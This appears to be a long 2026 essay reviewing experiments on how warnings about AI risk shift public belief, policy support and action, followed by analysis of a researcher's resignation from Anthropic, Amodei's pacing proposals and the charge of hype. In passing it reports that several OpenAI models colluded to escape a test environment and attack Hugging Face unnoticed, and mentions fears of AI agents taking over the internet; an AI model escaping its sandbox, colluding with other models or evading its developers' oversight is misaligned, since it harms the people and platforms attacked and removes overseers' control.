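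People also change their answers for very little reason. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Katja Grace describes polls that she and Nathan Young ran with about 570 Americans in total. They asked participants for the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave people substantially disempowered, presented one of eleven arguments, and asked again. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

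One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which said only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. People found it more compelling than all but two of the others, and two of the genuine arguments did worse at raising estimates. Grace calls the polls small and scrappy, but the dummy is a useful check that is missing from many studies done more carefully. If an argument about music does about as well as arguments about extinction, much of the change in estimates must be noise.

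In the first of these polls, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate and only seven raised it. Without the counterarguments, more people raised their estimate than lowered it. Most experiments show people only a warning, but people who come across one in the news will usually also hear someone disagree with it, so the experiments may overstate the effect of warnings.

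The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. A reader of the post suggested this was because the argument mentioned a 5% chance of extinction as an example of what experts believe. Participants had started with an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%, so the expert figure may have reassured them. Campaigners who quote the researchers' median of 5% could have the same problem.

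The organisers of the Harvard event described earlier also surveyed the audience before and after it, without a control group. In March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, then answered questions from a moderator and the audience for about 50 minutes. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 89 of the roughly 180 attendees answered both surveys. Their median estimate of the risk rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

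The average estimate rose by only about six points, less than the 20 that the change in the median suggests. People had to choose a band, so a few of them crossing a boundary were enough to move the median by a whole band. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. The share who strongly agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

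Among the 15 people who had heard little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Perhaps the newcomers were hearing good arguments for the first time, or perhaps they felt more pressure to agree with the speaker, who also co-wrote the survey. The moderator raised objections, including that models trained on human writing may be better at understanding human values. Soares could answer them on the spot, whereas nobody could answer objections to the arguments in Grace and Young's first poll, and this may be why the moderator's objections did not push estimates down.

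### Telling people how soon

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more about transformative AI when they are told it will arrive sooner, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three were told that it would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth was given no date. In the texts, experts predicted that AI could replace many kinds of workers, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Giving a date also means people don't have to extrapolate a series of doublings, which most of them do badly.

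Forecasts with nearer dates did not make people more worried about losing jobs than forecasts with later dates did. They also did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found modestly more concern about unemployment caused by technology than in the control group, but no difference in policy preferences.

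UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) also reports that people hardly changed their estimates of when jobs would disappear. When each group was compared separately with the control group, only the group that read about 2060 was significantly more worried. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than a date two years away. The result may also be due to chance, because a significant effect in one group but not another does not show that the two groups differ.

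The experiment could also have missed small effects. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, two groups of that size will often differ by three or four percentage points by chance, and the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about eight points or more. Menon and Zhang can therefore rule out a large change in support for retraining, but not one of two or three points.

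With 2026 nearly over, the people who shrugged at the earliest forecast seem to have been right.

### Jobs and children, or extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues base their advice to talk about jobs and children on a test they ran in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Pollsters use this method, called *maximum difference scaling*, because people who rate messages one by one tend to give high marks to nearly all of them.

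Of the six themes, messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored moderately well, and messages about extinction scored lowest. Extinction ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

Trippenbach and colleagues present these scores as a measure of which messages would get people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. But participants only chose between sentences on a screen, and a person can find a sentence compelling without acting on it. In the team's own focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

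A ranking also can't show whether the lowest-ranked message works, because one message has to come last even if all 18 would make people more willing to act than silence would. A ranking based on averages favours messages that many people like a little over messages that move a few people strongly. That suits a campaign that wants votes, but one that needs volunteers might do better with the second kind.

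Three messages are a small sample of a theme. The mental health theme scored badly mainly because of one message, about a chatbot that had been a good therapist until it made the user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's score was about average. The four authors work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. They know more about campaigning than most academics, but they recommend the sort of campaign that organisations like theirs would run.

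They also looked at Google searches, which people make without a pollster prompting them. Searches for "AI extinction" hardly rose around events such as the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In August 2025, after news reports about a teenager's suicide, searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply and searches for "AI regulation" rose too. News coverage may have caused both increases, and people who look up regulation do not necessarily want more of it.

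A campaign can combine several themes. The consultancy Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal Americans reacted to a script as they heard it. The script moved from present harms to catastrophic ones, then to proposals for regulation. In the first round, it supported the catastrophic part with warnings from the heads of AI companies, which did not convince conservatives. In the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of an AI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

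Engagious concludes that a real example made catastrophe plausible. However, it also changed other parts of the script between rounds, did not assign people to the two versions at random, and published no figures. The question of themes also looks less important because people in the first round supported the six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

### Speeches and petitions in three countries

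The largest single experiment also comes closest to measuring action. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Three groups each read a different short speech by an invented politician, and a control group read none. In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and growing profits for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, he or she predicted new jobs and higher productivity, and promised to promote AI. The third speech was balanced between the two.

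In the control group, 64% of people wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic speech raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced speech by 4.0, while the optimistic one reduced it by 2.6. People who had read the pessimistic speech were 12 points more likely to mention job losses when explaining their view.

The speeches did less to change support for particular policies. All three, including the one that praised AI, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and training, so just mentioning AI may have been enough. But people who read the pessimistic speech were clearly more in favour of a robot tax than people who read the optimistic one.

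Battiston and colleagues then asked whether people would sign one of three Change.org petitions that matched the three speeches. In the control group, 45% said they would. The optimistic speech reduced this by 3.0 percentage points and the balanced one by 3.5. The pessimistic speech, the only one that was purely a warning, had no significant effect on willingness to sign, so the claim in the paper's subtitle that politicising AI reduces the potential for mobilisation does not apply to it.

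On the last page of the survey, people who had said they would sign could follow a link to do so. About 43% of the whole sample had said yes, and 320 people, or 3% of the sample, signed, which is roughly one in 15 of those who had said they would. Some may have lost interest because they had to answer several more questions before reaching the link. The website did not record which speech each signatory had read, so it is unknown whether the warnings led to any of the signatures.

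Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no differences in the policies the groups supported. The follow-up was smaller, with perhaps 700 or 800 people in each group. It would probably have detected the original effect of nearly seven points if all of it had persisted, but could easily have missed an effect half that size. It also came after an American election and the collapse of the German government, which gave people much else to think about.

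### Fear and something to do about it

Health campaigners have argued for decades about whether it helps to frighten people. The best-known theory is the *extended parallel process model*, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992. In this model, people first judge how serious a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems minor, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they then judge *efficacy*, meaning whether the proposed response would work and whether they can help bring it about.

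What people do next depends on that second judgement. According to *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*, which describes a trial of messages about alcohol, frightened people try to control either the danger or their own fear. A smoker who believes that quitting prevents cancer and feels able to quit will try to, while one who feels unable to quit can reduce the fear by deciding that the warnings are exaggerated. A frightening message may therefore do more harm than saying nothing if it doesn't show people how to reduce the danger.

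*From Emotion to Expression* (2026) summarises the main support for this theory, Witte and Mike Allen's 2000 review of earlier experiments. They found that strong fear appeals with clear solutions changed attitudes and behaviour more than weak ones did, and that fear without a way to cope could backfire. But according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, other researchers think fear appeals provoke defensive reactions and rarely work, and public health bodies disagree about whether to use them.

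Studies of frightening messages have measured attitudes and intentions much more often than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and, to a lesser degree, intentions. The only reviewed study that measured behaviour compared flipcharts about tetanus with and without a frightening element, and found no difference in how many people got vaccinated.

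Efficacy may also matter less than the theory suggests. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* examined 30 meta-analyses, each combining many experiments on a feature of persuasive messages, such as whether a message presented its solution as effective. These choices generally made little difference to how persuasive the messages were.

In the most relevant test on AI, a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three articles said that advanced AI might lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One covered only the risks, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

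The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% gave the risk of an existential catastrophe the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who gave it the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. The article also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among those who had read the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. Johanna found that readers of the hopeful article were more confident that regulation would work, and that this confidence was correlated with support for it, as the theory would predict. But people who already favour a policy tend to say it will work, so the support may have caused the confidence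 rather than the other way round.

Two of the results fit the theory poorly. If people need both fear and a solution, the mixed article should have done best, but there is no sign that it did. The frightening article contained no solution and should have led people to dismiss the danger, yet it increased both their estimates of the risk and their support for regulation. Perhaps the survey question about a federal agency served as the missing solution, since frightened people could say yes and feel that something might be done.

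A proper test of the theory would need four articles, one for each combination of a mild or severe threat with a weak or convincing remedy. Johanna's articles varied fear and hope together, and there was only one article of each kind, so some other feature of the writing may explain the results. Johanna also warns that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

The theory also fits AI poorly because it comes from research on dangers that people can avoid on their own. Getting vaccinated makes a person safer whatever the neighbours do, but writing to a politician about superintelligence doesn't unless many others write too and politicians pass a law that works. Readers therefore have to believe in other people's efforts as well as their own, and a phone number at the bottom of the page may not be enough.

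### Thoughts of death

Another reason to avoid talking about extinction, according to Trippenbach and colleagues, is that people push away reminders of their own death. They draw on *terror management theory*, which holds that people cope with knowing they will die by clinging to beliefs that give life meaning, such as patriotism. A reminder of death should make them defend those beliefs more strongly. On this view, the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may get attention at first but then lead most people to dismiss the message.

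*Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes how psychologists usually test terror management theory. Some participants write about their own death and others about something neutral, such as watching television. After a short distraction, everyone reads an essay that praises or criticises their country and rates how much they like the essay. The theory predicts that participants who wrote about death will like the patriotic essay more than the others do. Treger and colleagues ran a set of these experiments and did not find the predicted effects.

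Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues had similar trouble when they repeated a 2001 experiment in which thoughts of death had made people prefer an essay describing humans as distinct from animals. They found no such effect in 128 volunteers (*Are we truly special and unique?*, 2019).

*Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) combined 64 results on the related prediction that people who have thought about death will follow whatever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations, which is small to medium. But researchers are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. Schindler and colleagues corrected for this in several ways and got estimates from 0.15 to −0.36, so there may be no effect.

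Even if the theory were right, it might not apply to AI, because liking a patriotic essay is very different from refusing to believe a warning. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence about AI. The existing experiments are evidence against applying the theory this way, since texts about extinction increased concern in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, and so did the frightening article in Johanna's.

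However, these experiments can't rule out that people avoid warnings by not reading them. Participants had agreed to take a survey and read whatever came up, whereas someone scrolling through the news can skip a story about extinction. To measure that, a researcher would have to show people competing headlines and count how often they open the ones about extinction.

Extinction may also have ranked last among the messages because people tend to find a warning more compelling when they think the event is likely. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought catastrophic harms were less likely than present ones.

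### Belief, preference and action

Many of these results seem to conflict because the researchers measured different things. A person may come to believe that AI is dangerous without wanting a new law, or want a law without doing anything to get it passed.

| What people read or heard | Belief or worry | Policy preference | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines about catastrophe (10,800 people in three experiments) | Up about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale | Not in the main results | Not in the main results |
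| A date for transformative AI (2,440) | Slightly more worry about jobs, with all dates combined | No change detected | Not measured |
| A speech predicting job losses (11,418, including other groups) | 12 points more likely to mention job losses | 7 points more in favour of intervention, gone or much weaker after two months | No clear change in willingness to sign a petition |
| A frightening article (1,200, including other groups) | Highest risk rating up from 2% to 9% | More support for regulation and a pause | Slightly stronger intentions to read and talk about the risks |
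| A talk at Harvard (89, no control group) | Average estimate up six points | 12 points more strongly agree that the risk is a priority | Not measured |

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people who saw AI as more of a risk had a stronger preference for regulation that puts safety ahead of innovation. This is a correlation, and something else, such as distrust of large companies, may cause both attitudes. Even if worry does make people want stricter rules, a single text would have little effect on their support. Suppose each extra point of worry on a five-point scale makes people eight percentage points more likely to support a law. A text that raises worry by a quarter of a point would then raise support by two percentage points, which an experiment the size of Menon and Zhang's would usually miss.

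The choice of policy probably also matters. Johanna asked people about an agency to regulate AI just after they had read that AI might get out of control, so the policy addressed the danger they had read about. Menon and Zhang asked about measures such as a universal basic income, on which many Americans already have firm views for reasons unrelated to AI. Someone may be convinced that AI will take jobs and still think a basic income costs too much.

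Most of the researchers asked their questions within minutes of the warning. Only Battiston and colleagues checked again months later, and they found no lasting change in policy preferences. One short speech may be a poor guide to the effects of a real campaign, because people hear real warnings many times, from different sources and alongside news about what AI has done. We can't tell from these experiments whether repetition would make the effects build up or make people bored.

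Campaigners may also need a much smaller effect than a survey experiment can detect. Suppose a warning raises the number of people who write to their representative from one in every thousand to two. An experiment would need more than 20,000 people in each group to detect that increase reliably. In a British constituency of 70,000 voters, the same increase would mean about 70 more letters.

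## Who is believed: insiders, companies and the charge of hype

In most experiments on AI warnings, researchers vary the text and tell participants little about its author. Outside experiments, people usually know who is speaking and judge the warning partly by that. In September 2026, a little-known researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that more senior people had already given, and his got far more attention than theirs. Some of his colleagues publicly agreed with him, and then the company's chief executive did too. Critics replied that companies that sell AI profit from talk about how powerful it is.

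### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate, but did not say it was fake. He said that researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped.

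In another of his seven posts, Coxon wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that senior people toned down their fears for the press. He also wrote that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving AI models' capabilities.

Others in the industry were already worried. Shortly before, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, several OpenAI models had worked together to escape a test environment and attack Hugging Face, a platform for AI research, without their developers noticing.

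Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account.

Coxon described what his colleagues thought could happen by about 2030, without giving a probability, while Hubinger gave his own probability for a period that runs to 2036. People soon confused the two statements. In the summary at the top of *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the blogger paddo gives Hubinger's 10% as a probability for "this decade". Davila Montenegro (2026) warns in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that people who repeat such a statement tend to drop the word "could" and keep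 the date. Predicting extinction by 2030 is also a larger claim than it seems, because AI might become dangerous by then without anyone having deployed it in a way that defeats every safeguard and kills everyone.

Coxon's first post had more than 115 million views on 9 September, more than 150 million the next day and 169 million by 13 September. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that it had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X was counting views rather than people, as with Shumer's essay. Many who saw the first post probably did not read on. The post about AI killing everyone had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it on 10 September, about a sixth of the first post's total that day. These numbers do not measure how many people believed him.

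The day after he resigned, Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. Axios' *Scoop* quotes him saying he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still held shares in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected the race to pressure it to cut corners.

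### Amodei's plan

On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The attack on Hugging Face also worried him, because he thought that within six to 12 months a similar group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

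1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this step whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

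The day after the essay appeared, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting the training of models. He also thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weaker ones available then.

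By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include mandatory testing and "speed limits" to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement. Amodei still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he feared authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

### Why this warning spread

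Coxon's argument was not new, and he was not a senior figure. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he posted that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and the post got about 6 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril, which got about a million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Coxon's exit as at least the fifth prominent departure or mass statement of this kind since 2023.

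paddo thinks that the difference was the response from inside the companies. After earlier resignations, colleagues had mostly stayed silent. This time the person responsible for alignment at Coxon's own company agreed with him, and gave a number. This created some of the common knowledge that the organisers of the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* had wanted.

Lichtenberg gives more weight to timing. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, most people were still astonished by ChatGPT, and data centres were not a political issue. By September 2026, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. People angry about their electricity bills had a reason to share a post accusing AI companies of recklessness, even if they had never thought about superintelligence.

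Another possible reason is that the Hugging Face attack had given people a real example. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) mentions this along with fears about jobs. Coxon had also prepared the launch, as is ordinary for an announcement, so the post did not spread entirely by chance. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that specialise in AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes.

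Chance may still have had a large part in it. Lichtenberg describes the *availability cascade*, an idea from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible the more they hear it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. In a related process, the *information cascade*, people copy what they see others do instead of relying on their own judgement. If a thousand people share a post because a few hundred did so before them, the thousand shares are hardly more evidence than the few hundred. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's huge audience is not a reason to believe him more than Sharma.

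Nobody can separate these causes using a single event, since they all came together, but the comparison with Sharma helps a little. Sharma also resigned from Anthropic, at about the time opposition to data centres first reached a majority, but attracted less than a hundredth of the views. This suggests that hostility to data centres was not enough without the summer's incidents, the public agreement or some luck.

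### The complaint that he told people nothing to do

When a friend who reports on arts and culture asked Forlini what to do about the "impending AI apocalypse", Forlini could not find an answer in Coxon's posts. She complained that he had named no project to shut down, proposed no law and published no emails or other proof. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of spreading fear by being vague and expected "terrible policy" to result. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon was not a whistleblower, because he had revealed no private information about wrongdoing.

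People who demanded proof partly misunderstood Coxon's warning. He claimed that competition pushes companies towards a danger their own staff recognise, and he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic cut corners to beat its rivals, so there may have been no incriminating email to publish. Hubinger's reply also confirmed Coxon's account of what people inside the company believed, which was the part of his claim that outsiders could least easily check.

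The complaint about action is stronger. Coxon appealed mainly to other AI researchers, asking them to consider calling for different conditions. He mentioned a temporary ban but did not tell ordinary readers whom to ask for one. The theory of fear appeals predicts that some readers will dismiss a danger if they are not told what to do about it, although the evidence for the theory is mixed. Other people on social media soon suggested calling legislators. Forlini herself still thought the posts were useful, because a warning without documents might make it easier for other employees to speak.

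### What a resignation is evidence of

A *costly signal* is a statement that is more believable because the speaker gives something up by making it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger from AI is serious. Imagine 1,000 possible worlds that fit everything this person knows, with the danger serious in 100 of them. In each world, an employee of an AI company may or may not give a warning.

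| | Warning that costs nothing | Warning that costs the speaker a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Given in the 100 worlds where the danger is serious | 20 | 12 |
| Given in the 900 worlds where it is not | 90 | 18 |
| Chance that the danger is serious, after a warning | 20 in 110, or 18% | 12 in 30, or 40% |

A warning that requires no personal sacrifice comes in 20% of the cases where the danger is serious and 10% of the others, since some people like attention or have quarrelled with their boss. Because it is twice as likely when the danger is serious, it raises the probability of serious danger from 10% to about 18%. When a warning does require a sacrifice, fewer people give it in either case, but those without a good reason are the most likely to drop out. It comes in 12% of the serious cases and only 2% of the others. That makes it six times as likely when the danger is serious, so it raises the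 probability from 10% to 40%.

Making a sacrifice to give a warning mainly shows that the speaker is sincere, and sincere people can be wrong. Suppose a typical AI researcher has a 60% chance of becoming sincerely alarmed if the danger is serious, and a 30% chance if it is not, because alarm is common among the researcher's friends. Sincere alarm is then only twice as likely if the danger is serious. Someone who initially put the chance of serious danger at 10% should raise it to no more than about 18%, even if they are certain the researcher is sincere.

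It is hard to say how much Coxon gave up. He lost his job and all his Anthropic shares just as the company was preparing to go public, and he said he was leaving the industry. Axios contrasts him with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and had presumably kept their shares. But Coxon suddenly became famous, and he kept his shares in OpenAI, which was also preparing to go public. Those shares might gain value if the public came to see AI as immensely powerful, or lose value if governments imposed strict rules.

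Coxon's short time at Anthropic raises a different doubt, about what he could have known. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, whose reply appears in Osterhout (2026), *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Axios reports that he was there for four months, and he had worked at OpenAI before that. His work on pretraining would have shown him how quickly models were improving, but it was not research into controlling them, so Hubinger is the better witness on control.

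### Thousands of possible resignations

The calculation above works if the listener picked out the employee before knowing what the employee would do. But people heard of Coxon because he resigned, and the leading AI companies have thousands of employees, some of whom will resign in alarm whether or not the alarm is justified.

Suppose 5,000 employees could resign with a public warning. In a given year, each has a six in 1,000 chance of doing so if the danger is serious, and a one in 1,000 chance if it is not. For any one employee, a warning is six times as likely if the danger is serious, just as before. But the chance that *at least one* of the 5,000 gives a warning is more than 99% in either case. Somebody who learns only that an employee has resigned in alarm should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the danger is serious from 10% to about 10.1%.

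The number of resignations is much more informative. In this example there would be about 30 a year if the danger were serious and about five if it were not. But nobody knows the real rates, and resignations are not independent, because one can encourage the next. Newspapers also have no reason to report on the employees who looked at the same evidence and stayed. Their staying is weak evidence too, because they are very well paid.

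Selection is less of a problem with Hubinger, because only one person leads alignment science at Anthropic, and someone who wanted an expert opinion might have chosen to ask him anyway. Even so, he volunteered his answer, and Anthropic was likely to have someone with his views in that job, because its founders left OpenAI to build a company more concerned with safety and it attracts people who share that concern. Marks and Benton also work there and have probably read many of the same arguments, so three endorsements from Anthropic are weaker evidence than three from unconnected experts. An anonymous survey of everyone at each company, with a high response rate, would avoid most of these problems.

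### The charge that warnings are marketing

AI that could kill everyone must be extremely powerful, and a company that sells it may hope investors notice the power more than the danger. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, notes that this round of warnings came when AI companies were about to go public. Quartz had already described Amodei's January essay on AI's dangers as partly a "positioning statement".

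The timing of the warnings is weak evidence of hype, because they also followed the summer's incidents. Amodei had been warning about AI for years before Anthropic planned to sell shares, and people with nothing to sell, from Wiener to Yudkowsky, had given similar warnings before the company existed. Benthall accepts that the concern is old. If Coxon is right that executives sound calmer in public than in private, that also counts against the charge, because executives using fear as advertising would sound more alarmed in public. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, the blogger saanyaojha rejects the accusation that Amodei stokes fear to protect Anthropic's market position, and sees him as a man who feels obliged to describe what he expects. This is only an impression of his character, as are many of the accusations.

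Other people in the industry seem to think public fear is bad for business. A week before Coxon resigned, Altman said AI companies had done a "terrible job" of telling the public about the benefits to come.

Even if the charge of hype is right, it does not show that AI is safe. If a company would give the same warning whether or not the danger was serious, its warning is not evidence either way, and a listener who thought serious danger was 10% likely should still think so. Hamiel (2026) goes further in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* and calls the claim of extinction preposterous. Supporting that view requires an argument about what AI can do, which an argument about motives cannot replace.

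### Warnings that invite regulation

Companies that warn about AI also invite governments to restrict them, which is an unusual way to advertise a product. In June 2026, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were moving far too slowly for the technology. He has also called for mandatory government vetting of the most advanced models before release.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that all of his proposals happen to benefit Anthropic. A rule requiring every company to carry out tests Anthropic already performs would cost Anthropic little and burden its competitors. Karpf also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale of shares.

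Karpf objects mainly to evaluators whom a company admits voluntarily. Banks accept resident inspectors because the law requires it and regulators can impose heavy fines. An evaluator at Anthropic would sit beside employees who earn far more for similar work, and would sooner or later be tempted to apply for a job there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that Enron paid well and that failed to stop Enron's fraud. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small, is not really independent, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. Karpf would rather the government enforce existing law and hold companies liable for the harm their products do.

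How strong a signal a company's warning sends therefore depends on which rules it asks for. A company gives up little by asking for tests that it already carries out. Anthropic could lose more from Amodei's speed limits, since by Karpf's account it was winning the race. But if every company slowed down together, Anthropic might keep its lead, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage". paddo complained that his agreement with Coxon had required no sacrifice. A company would give up much more, and so send a stronger signal, by slowing down alone while its rivals continued, though Amodei would object that this hands the lead to less careful developers.

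Critics also say that talk of extinction distracts people from more ordinary harms. Benthall breaks a risk into a hazard, the things exposed to it, and how vulnerable they are. He finds "AI" too vague to count as a hazard, and thinks ordinary losses are far more likely than everyone dying. In experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of such distraction among individual readers.

Karpf's preferred remedy, legal liability, would help with many of the harms AI does now. If courts made companies pay when their products help scammers or encourage suicide, the companies would have a reason to prevent it. Liability is a much weaker protection against extinction, because no court could make a company pay afterwards. A government that accepted all of Karpf's criticisms of Amodei would still need some way to prevent the worst harms.

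### Scientists and journalists as speakers

The economists Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested whether the effect of a message depends on who delivers it. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, they randomly assigned 2,142 American adults to five groups. Four groups read a short text about AI and the environment, either positive or negative, from either a scientist or a journalist. The fifth read nothing. Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100, and the group that read nothing averaged 8.5.

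| | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Change after the positive text | +20 | +21 |
| Change after the negative text | −28 | −30 |

The content had a large effect and the speaker almost none. Brodeur and colleagues measured many other outcomes, and the speaker made a significant difference to only one, people's interest in fridges that use AI. That result could easily be due to chance. They also cite an earlier experiment on home heating in which four kinds of messenger were about equally effective.

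However, the journalist in this experiment was reporting what scientists had found, so participants may have trusted the scientists in both cases. Neither speaker had anything obvious to gain or lose, whereas people argued about Coxon and Amodei largely because of their shares. The texts were also about energy use, which is easier to measure than the chance of extinction. People may rely more on the speaker when they have no other way to judge a claim.

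Although the negative text was only about the environment, it also made participants expect AI to be worse for humanity in general, by about 10 points on the same kind of scale. This somewhat supports Lichtenberg's explanation, as it suggests that complaints about data centres can make people gloomier about AI as a whole.

Brodeur and colleagues did not test company executives. Warnings from the heads of AI companies failed to convince conservatives in Engagious' focus groups, but the consultancy did not test the same warnings from anyone else. A better test would show each person the same warning, attributed at random to a chief executive, a professor, an employee who had kept valuable shares or an employee who had given them up. Comparing the results for the two employees would show how much the sacrifice itself persuades people.

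## From worry to political demand

Polls in September 2026 found that most Americans were worried about AI and wanted companies to develop it more slowly. Much of this worry predated that month's warnings. But earlier in the year, few voters had ranked AI among the country's biggest problems, so a politician could agree with the public about AI and do nothing without losing many votes.

### What Americans said in September

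Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) reports that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Given four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% of respondents wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Only 24% had at least some trust in the leaders of these companies.

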